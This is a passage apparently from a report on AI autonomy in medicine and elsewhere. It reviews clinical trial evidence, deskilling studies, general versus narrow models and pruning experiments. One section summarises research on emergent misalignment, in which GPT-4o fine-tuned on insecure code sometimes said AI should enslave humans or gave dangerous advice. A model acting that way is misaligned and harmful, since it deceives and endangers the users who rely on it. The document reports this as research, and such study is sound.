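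The trial did not establish the 12 per cent cut in interval cancers reported in AusDoc's headline. The rates amount to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

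They also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. It can be worked out from the table:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. Almost all the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If those cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000 women, but they fell by only 0.21. This suggests most of the extra cancers were slower-growing. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but others may be treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

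*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains elsewhere. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. In Denmark's national programme, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

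At least one radiologist still read every scan in MASAI. The trial supports dropping the second radiologist for most scans, but Jessie Gommers, the lead researcher, says in HealthDay's *AI-assisted mammograms catch more hard-to-detect breast cancers, clinical trial shows* that it does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

### Mammograms without a human reader

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a bolder rule, under which scans that an AI program rated low-risk needed no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI's help. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues had the program rate the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. The rule excluded about two-thirds of the scans from human reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

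The results depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but recalled about 13 more women per 1,000. That is roughly eight extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about two among the first 80,000 women in MASAI. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture, detection and recalls stayed about the same. According to Cancer.fr, the trial tested whether the AI strategy was non-inferior on both detection and recalls, so the rise in recalls makes the result mixed.

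No woman's result depended on the AI alone. Every scan also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by the program's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. This kept the women safe and let the researchers compare both methods on the same scans. But the study could not show how radiologists would perform over the years if they read only the most suspicious third of scans and rarely saw a healthy breast.

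The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study had a similar design. Researchers in Stockholm used the scans of 55,581 women to compare the usual two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI, AI alone, and two radiologists plus AI. AuntMinnie reported the main finding under the headline *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Even with "AI alone", however, scans whose AI score passed a set level went to a meeting of radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so the AI only chose which scans the radiologists would discuss.

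British researchers have tested AI as a replacement for the second reader of mammograms, mostly on old scans. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes the largest part of their work, which used 115,973 scans from 2015 and 2016. The AI's readings did not affect the women's care, so this part of the study is closer to a benchmark than to a trial. The case for letting AI clear mammograms by itself rests on good evidence of accuracy, but none of these studies let AI clear a scan without a human also reading it.

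### An eye test that decides alone

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States, where fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects the condition without a doctor interpreting the images. It was the first such system authorised in any field of medicine.

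A member of staff at an ordinary clinic takes four photographs, two of each eye. One program checks their quality within seconds and prompts for retakes if necessary. A second checks for typical signs of damage, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into a single result. A patient with more than mild disease should see an eye specialist. American guidelines recommend that the others have another test in a year.

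Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider images and retinal thickness scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers compared the device's results with those grades. They had set targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity, the share of healthy people that the test correctly clears.

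Among the 819 people with complete results, the device identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. It would have referred 238 people, 65 of them unnecessarily. It identified all 16 people with the most advanced form. After adjusting for the deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2 per cent and specificity at 90.7 per cent. Both figures exceeded the targets, although the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8 per cent. If the device had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a grade from the reading centre, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

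An almost identical version had detected 97 per cent of cases in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected the drop in the clinics. In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same images that the software analysed, so they could not find damage the images did not show. In the clinics, newly trained staff took the photographs, and the patients were more like those a doctor would normally see. A hospital relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the device to miss 3 per cent of cases, but it missed about 13 per cent.

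The trial did not compare the device directly with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes caught 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Those figures suggest that the device reaches expert level at this task, but they come from different patients, and IDx, the company that made the device, employed at least one of the paper's authors.

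A specialist's eye examination covers much more than this task. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the device did not flag six of them. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with signs associated with another disease, macular degeneration. The device was not built to find either condition, but a patient who receives a clear result may believe their eyes are healthy.

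The strongest argument for the device is that many patients would otherwise have no test. If fewer than half of patients see a specialist, and disease is equally common among the rest, then even perfect specialists would find fewer than half of the cases. A device that every patient used during a routine visit would find about 87 per cent. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in a later randomised trial, ACCESS, stand-alone AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100 per cent. The trial shows that the device can reach people who miss their examinations, though completing a test does not guarantee that a patient will keep their sight.

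*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the maker reports use of the system in more than 1,000 clinics and accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians. Accepting liability is unusual, and it gives the company a direct reason to care about errors. But errors are hard to notice, because after a clear result it may be a year before anyone examines the patient's eyes again.

Other stand-alone products have followed. EyeArt caught 95.7 per cent of cases that needed referral in a study of 30,405 screening visits in England. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective studies of AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a test at eight American clinics of a newer version of IDx-DR that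 works with a cheaper, handheld camera. Several products have been tested in real clinics, but employees of AEYE Health, which makes AEYE-DS, helped write the paper on it, and the maker of IDx-DR paid for the study of the newer version.

### Advice during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software watches the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor decides what to do about each one, so the software is purely a tool. Researchers usually measure success by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

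*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, the adenoma detection rate averaged 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. It adds that the American Gastroenterological Association still made no recommendation for or against the software, because the evidence that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths was too weak. The extra detections may matter little, since in one trial that Sánchez reviews, the gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre.

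Some clinics saw no gain from AI. In a three-month trial at Stanford, the adenoma detection rate was 40.1 per cent with AI and 41.8 per cent without it, and the unit stopped using the software. Trials also differ on which doctors benefit. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the rate rose from 46.6 to 59.1 per cent overall, with a clear gain among experts but not among less experienced doctors. A Norwegian trial found a clear gain among less experienced doctors but not among experts. Both trials separated the groups at 1,000 colonoscopies and used the same brand of software, so the difference may come from chance or from how the doctors used it.

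### What happens when the AI is off

AI advice may also affect how doctors perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether doctors used AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent).

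The confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If AI caused the fall, the result supports the worry of Mitchell and colleagues that long use of AI makes people less able to check it. It would also mean that an approval step can lose much of its value within months while formally remaining in place.

But the study was observational and did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. One big change was that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Nobody can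 check this, because the study had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, an omission Zhou calls important.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They could not adjust for differences they had not measured, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4 per cent of those without it, compared with 28.4 per cent in the first period. These figures fit two explanations. The doctors may have lost skill, with the software making up for about half of the loss. Alternatively, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection in every colonoscopy, while the software added its usual few points.

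The fall was also uneven, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, a drop that chance could explain. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which often happens when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for patients, did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if doctors who work with AI get worse without it, the control groups in randomised trials may have received unusually poor care, which would make AI look better than it is. At the Polish clinics, results with AI were about 3 points better than results without it in the second period, but about 3 points worse than results in the first period. Zhou replies that testing this explanation requires checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI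 before.

Two later studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, much as in Poland. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

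Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran the Norwegian trial and reported it in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted growths of at least 5 mm, which doctors can judge by eye without waiting for laboratory results. Less experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 31.9 per cent of patients at first, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent after its removal. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance between the first and last phases.

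Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, since the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI by the last phase. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully without it. The Japanese results count against this explanation, because those doctors also kept using AI and showed no decline. The Polish study is therefore a reason for clinics to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is too weak to establish that AI deskills them. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order.

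### Results by level of autonomy

| Role of the AI | Best evidence of benefit | Null, mixed or negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a doctor | Colonoscopy: more adenomas found across 44 randomised trials | No gain at Stanford or among experienced Norwegian doctors; lower unaided detection in Poland |
| Sorts cases for doctors | Mammography: more cancers found with 44 per cent less reading in MASAI | No proven fall in interval cancers |
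| Decides alone | Diabetic eye screening: 87 per cent sensitivity in primary care; more young people screened | More recalls in AITIC when AI cleared low-risk digital mammograms |

More autonomous systems did not have worse results in these trials. Advisory systems have been tested in the most trials, but their benefit depends on whether doctors need the help and use it well. An advisory system can also be inaccurate. Sánchez describes a program that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Having a doctor present did not make its warnings more accurate. When outside researchers tested it on pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis only 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve.

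The evidence for letting AI make decisions on its own is strongest in diabetic eye screening, where conditions are unusually favourable. The test covers one disease, the camera software rejects poor images, and a false alarm leads only to a specialist's examination. Many patients would otherwise go untested. A system that chose treatments, or that cleared mammograms two radiologists would otherwise have read, would need stronger evidence, because its mistakes would do more harm or because it would replace better care.

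## Specialised systems compared with general-purpose models

Each system in those clinical trials did one job. A hospital could instead give a scan to a general-purpose model, which could also draft the patient's letter and check her prescriptions. If general models read scans as well as dedicated programs do, hospitals will have little reason to buy the dedicated ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) begins with the claim that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are general ones. That was too broad even then, because AlphaFold and ECMWF's AI weather model are narrow, but it fits mathematics well.

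### Mathematics

In January 2024, DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a program for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. One part followed fixed rules to derive everything it could from a diagram. If this did not produce a proof, a small language model trained only on artificial geometry problems added a new point or line, and the first part ran again. DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past problems, close to the average for gold medallists.

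That summer, DeepMind ran an improved version on the 2024 olympiad problems alongside AlphaProof, which handled algebra and number theory. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and training on the proofs that passed the check. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Two mathematicians who had won olympiad gold medals marked the answers. But people had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours in total.

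A general-purpose model did better a year later. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems in that year's olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators marked them. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental language model, but former medallists recruited by the company marked those answers, rather than the olympiad's coordinators. Information about how both models were trained comes only from the companies.

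Gemini won with a mix of general and specialised training. Google said that it had given the model extra practice in multi-step reasoning and a collection of good solutions to learn from. AlphaProof also mixed the two, since it had relied on a version of Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into Lean. The main difference between the systems is that Gemini could also do many other things.

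Proofs written in Lean still have the advantage that a computer can check them. A proof that passes is correct, provided the Lean statement matches the original problem, whereas somebody has to read an English proof to find out whether it works. Harmonic, a start-up, reported a gold-level score on the 2025 problems with a specialised system that wrote its answers in Lean.

The olympiad results weaken the case for narrow systems but not for tool mode. Gemini read six problems and returned written proofs for people to mark, so it reached expert level without acting on anything. The move from specialised to general-purpose models matters more for the stability claim, because a company can connect Gemini to a command line, whereas nobody could turn AlphaGeometry into an office assistant.

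### Questions from doctors

General models caught up even earlier on medical exams. Google had built Med-PaLM by giving a general language model further training in medicine. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4, with elaborate prompting but no such training, scored 90.2 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best of fourteen language models beat the experts' score of 87 per cent on the same kind of question by 7.7 percentage points. It only narrowly beat the experts on questions about research papers and fell short of their 90 per cent on a third set of questions.

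Doctors' own questions are a harder test, and two studies from June 2026 reached different conclusions about which systems answer them best. Both tested OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. The company behind it says about 40 per cent of physicians use it.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, marked by a panel of three AI models, and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. For the physicians' questions, three doctors from a panel of 12 marked each answer without knowing which system had written it.

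OpenEvidence called for the study to be retracted. It complained that general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, a weakness the journal's reviewers had also pointed out. It also accused the researchers of hiding a plan to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. The benchmark complaint doesn't apply to the 100 real queries, which two outside experts interviewed by Spichak considered the most convincing part of the study.

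The second study came out the other way. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written which. For each system, they calculated

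win difference = 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons,

with ties counting as neither. A system that always won would score 100, and one that won as often as it lost would score 0.

| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for patient care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence supplied this study's questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid the 1.2 per cent who completed it. These physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage because its answer was the shorter one in 83 per cent of its comparisons. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because their answers were about as long as its own.

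In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. According to Feng, Patel and colleagues, the NYU queries came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and doctors may use ChatGPT and OpenEvidence for different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who spoke to Spichak, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. When Feng, Patel and colleagues repeated their test on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark made by OpenAI, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 14.1, so some of its advantage probably came from the choice of questions.

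A third comparison favours the specialists more weakly. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items that physicians had written from Chinese-language materials. A system's score was the share of available marks it earned, and an answer with a dangerous error earned none. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first with 0.563. OpenEvidence followed with 0.449, just ahead of Kimi-K3, the best general-purpose model, which scored 0.446.

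All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guidelines correctly, so recalling facts no longer separates them. The hardest items gave a patient's laboratory report without saying what the problem was. OpenEvidence did best on these, but scored only 0.447. Baichuan-M4 was best at matching the report to published evidence but worst at recommending what to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, made the best recommendations. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class, because they tested only two and used OpenEvidence through its website rather than under the same conditions as the others.

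Medical training does less for smaller and older models. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open Gemma model, which often came second. The researchers warn that the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma was strong at classifying disorders and recalling facts but scored only 81.7 per cent on treatment plans, while the best general models reached about 96 per cent on open-ended tasks of this kind.

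Specialisation can still help in clinical question-answering if the underlying model is strong and its developers know what doctors ask. But OpenEvidence is narrow only in a loose sense. It writes free text about all of medicine, so it is closer to a general-purpose model adapted for medicine than to the device that looks for diabetic eye disease. None of these studies measured whether patients did better.

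### Reading scans

General models have quickly improved at reading scans. A laboratory at Ashoka University in India tests them on Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, a set of cases chosen to be difficult. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), published in September, reported that GPT-5, the best model, diagnosed 30 per cent of cases correctly, while board-certified radiologists managed 83 per cent. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent for trainees.

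The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers the second version of the test, which has 200 cases. A correct diagnosis given with full confidence earns the maximum for a case, an equally confident wrong one loses as much, and "I don't know" scores zero. The highest possible total is 2,000, so each case is worth up to ten points. Suppose two programs each get 110 cases right with full confidence. The one that gives wrong diagnoses with full confidence on the other 90 scores 200 points, while the one that answers "I don't know" on those 90 scores 1,100.

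The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from deciding when to leave a case to someone else, which a hospital would need any unsupervised system to do well. The laboratory has not yet published its full paper, so outsiders can't check how it chose the cases or how many radiologists took part.

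Models with special medical training did worse than the leading general-purpose models. The Decoder reports that the medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. But these were language models with broad medical knowledge, so their results are a poor guide to the performance of programs built to find one thing in one kind of image.

Specialised programs have done better than general models, although the direct evidence is old. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt and colleagues, 2026), a small network trained on children's wrist X-rays beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at finding fractures. *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology* reports that the general models in that study were right for only about 55 per cent of patients, barely better than chance. In the second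 paper's own set of children's fractures, however, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 90.2 per cent. The wrist study used mostly subtle fractures, while more than a third of the fractures in the second set were displaced (the broken ends had moved apart), and Gemini found all of those.

All three general models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 could do. Exam scores are also a poor substitute for direct tests. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that GPT-5.1 did not do significantly better with the images than with the question text alone, although the images did help Gemini 3 Pro.

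Health services have so far given dedicated products a formal role. *Between Accessibility and Reliability* notes that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, recommends selected fracture-detection programs for use in urgent care while clinics gather more evidence on them. Programs that read mammograms have also been tested on many thousands of patients in MASAI and similar trials. A general-purpose model might perform as well, but a hospital would need a comparable trial to know.

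### Why general models lead in some fields

General-purpose models have replaced specialised systems in olympiad mathematics and medical exams, but not AlphaFold, AI weather models or dedicated image readers. Which kind of system better answers doctors' everyday questions is still contested.

In the fields that general models have taken over, people can state and solve problems in words, and books and websites contain a great many worked examples. Training on all of this text helps in each field, because a proof and a diagnosis both require following an argument and noticing what doesn't fit. Other fields depend on measurements, such as the positions of atoms or the air pressure over the Atlantic. A model trained on every meteorology textbook could still lack the decades of gridded weather records that a forecasting model learns from.

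General models have learned from many images, but hospitals hold the largest labelled archives of scans. Some text-only tasks also depend on labelled data held by hospitals. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a classifier trained on one hospital's records sorted patients' requests better than a general language model and a medical one, each about 70 times its size. The comparison favoured the classifier because the other two models had never seen the hospital's data. This also explains the result, since the task was to apply that hospital's own categories, which a model cannot work out from medical knowledge alone.

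If this explanation is right, the boundary will move whenever general models learn from a new kind of data. The fast improvement on RadLE suggests that it may move next in radiology. Narrow systems seem more likely to keep their lead in weather forecasting and protein structure, although a company could add weather records to a general model's training.

### Training a network for one skill

Training only on code is the obvious way to build a system that is as good at programming as the best general models but knows nothing about viruses or persuasion. Michaud and colleagues looked for cases where this approach would fail, using an artificial task that let them control which skills depended on which.

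The task uses strings of 0s and 1s. The network has to report the parity of certain positions in the string, which is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A few extra bits at the start tell it which positions count. There were four simple skills, each covering a different set of four positions, and one composite skill that covered all 16:

*y* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*₁₆,

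where ⊕ means adding two bits and keeping only whether the result is odd. Parity is very hard to learn by gradual improvement. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, because the last bit flips the answer half the time.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they trained another 40 on the simple skills and the composite one together, 27 learned the composite skill, typically within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network trained on the mixture first learns each four-bit parity, then only has to combine four results. Networks with a single layer for intermediate results, which have less room to build one step on another, learned the composite skill less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly.

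This would explain why a model trained on broad data can beat one trained only on the target task. Writing a good program for a tax office, for example, draws on arithmetic, English and some idea of how offices work, and a model trained only on finished programs might take far longer to learn these. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaFold and the weather models also reached expert level on data from their own fields. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but not which real skills require it.

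### Cutting a general model down

If a skill does need broad training, developers could train a general model first and remove the rest afterward. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested it by pruning, which means deleting neurons that the wanted skill can do without. They gave each neuron *g* the score

*s_g* = |E[L(with *g*) − L(without *g*)]|,

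the size of the average change in the network's error L on the wanted task when they switched that neuron off. Then they deleted neurons from the lowest score upward.

Michaud and colleagues tried to separate two unrelated composite skills that small networks had learned. They deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the first skill, then trained the network a little more. The second skill often partly survived because the two shared neurons. How entangled the skills were depended on the random numbers from which training had started. After a further round of training on the first skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, the second skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning.

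Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with Python programming as the skill to keep. They compared it with training a small model from scratch and with distillation, which trains a small model to copy the outputs of a larger one. For a given size and amount of new training data, the pruned model predicted Python text best. They call this finding tentative because they did not tune each method fully. The pruned model also benefited from Llama's original training, so pruning is a good option mainly for people who already have a general model.

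Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them by an estimate of their score, once the model had trained a little more. If Llama had a distinct set of Python neurons, random deletion should have done much more damage. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities. Their smaller model was good at Python, which is useful, but anyone hoping to remove dangerous knowledge would need evidence that the knowledge was gone.

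Whether developers can do much better may depend on what general ability consists of. If a large model is mostly a collection of separate routines for different tasks, someone should eventually be able to extract the useful ones. Michaud and colleagues expect that narrow systems as strong as general ones could be hard to make if the model instead applies a single method of reasoning to everything.

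### Broad effects of narrow training

Most companies that want a specialised language model fine-tune a general one, which means training it further on examples of the job. This makes the model better at the job without making it narrow. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports tests by MedGemma's developers in which the model lost only a little of its general ability after medical training. The developers regard this as an advantage because medical work often involves non-medical tasks, but it also means that MedGemma is still a general-purpose model.

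Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without warning the user about the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice, when asked questions unrelated to programming. It did this about a fifth of the time on a selected set of such questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

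Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question normally and another very badly. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also found that the changes fine-tuning made to this activity on the training questions overlapped considerably with those it made on unrelated questions. This fits with the entangled skills in the pruning experiments, though Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of network and a different kind of training.

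Betley's training data was deliberately bad, and there is no reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning on good medical answers to produce a model that calls for enslaving people. But a company that fine-tunes a general model to handle insurance claims can't assume that only its handling of claims has changed, so it needs to test the model's other behaviour too. AlphaFold's developers did not have this problem because the program does nothing except output atomic positions.

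### The case for narrow tools where they can be built

A narrow system can be worth choosing even if a general one performs slightly better, partly because it can cost less to run. MedGemma's developers found a 500-fold difference in computing cost between its smallest version and the most expensive general model they compared it with. This difference may not matter for a clinic that reads a few scans a day, but it would for a national screening programme or for software that has to run on a cheap computer without an internet connection.

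Narrow systems are also easier to test. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a chest X-ray program trained on 874,858 images from one hospital in Bangkok. The program's main score is the chance that it ranks a scan showing a disease above one that doesn't. It averaged 99.4 per cent at that hospital and 97.0 per cent across 13 hospitals. These are the developers' own figures, but another hospital could repeat the test on its own scans and get a score that means the same thing.

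Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use policing as an example to argue that building a narrow tool produces much of the evidence a police force needs about safety. Developers must define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors. They can then check whether the tool makes more errors for one ethnic group than for another. With a general model, an officer can write a prompt without doing any of this.

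The outputs of general-purpose models are also harder to judge. A program that estimates the risk of reoffending gives a number with a known error rate, and an officer can compare it with what they know about the person. A general-purpose model might summarise a long case file in good prose, with every sentence true, but leave out the one visit that suggested a child was in danger. The officer would have to read the file to notice the omission, and the summary was meant to save them that work. Relins and Birks conclude that police cannot get the full time saving and still have meaningful oversight.

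They recommend that public services choose a narrow tool wherever the problem allows and the data and expertise to build one are available. A service that uses a general model instead should record why no narrow tool would do. They would also pause the use of general models in police operations until researchers have worked out how to test them for particular police tasks. A general model inside a product with only one button would still count as general, because it would keep its biases and its tendency to produce plausible explanations. OpenEvidence, a language model that answers in free text, would raise many of the same concerns.

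Relins and Birks count the difficulty of building narrow tools as an advantage, because it keeps the number of systems low enough for regulators to examine each one. Police chiefs with a backlog of cases would probably disagree. Relins and Birks accept that in many cases no narrow alternative will exist, and that narrow systems also have a poor record in criminal justice, including biased predictions of reoffending. Careful measurement revealed some of those biases, but often only after the systems were in use.

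Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, also overstates how much the type of model matters. If a general model only has to sort emergency calls into five categories, a police force can measure its errors on past calls as it would for a narrow classifier. The hospital study of patients' requests did this for both kinds of system. The difficulties that Relins and Birks describe are greatest when a model writes free text, and a force can avoid many of them by allowing only fixed answers. It would still have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and make sure that nobody also used the model to write the case summaries.

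## Experiments on what autonomy adds and what human approval costs

Comparing specialised systems with general-purpose ones reveals little about autonomy, because the systems also differ in training, size and age. A cleaner test is to use the same model throughout and vary only its freedom to search, use tools or act, or only what people do with its output. Few experiments do exactly this, but several come close.

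### Search without action

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, has two parts that researchers can test separately. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead through promising moves and likely replies. Without the search, the program plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability.

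DeepMind published ratings for both versions on the Elo scale, which converts a gap between two players into an expected result. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, the weaker one should score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

of the available points. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. A gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 211,000. Nobody could check such a figure by playing, but the gain was clearly enormous. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739, so search took the same network from well below that version to far above it.

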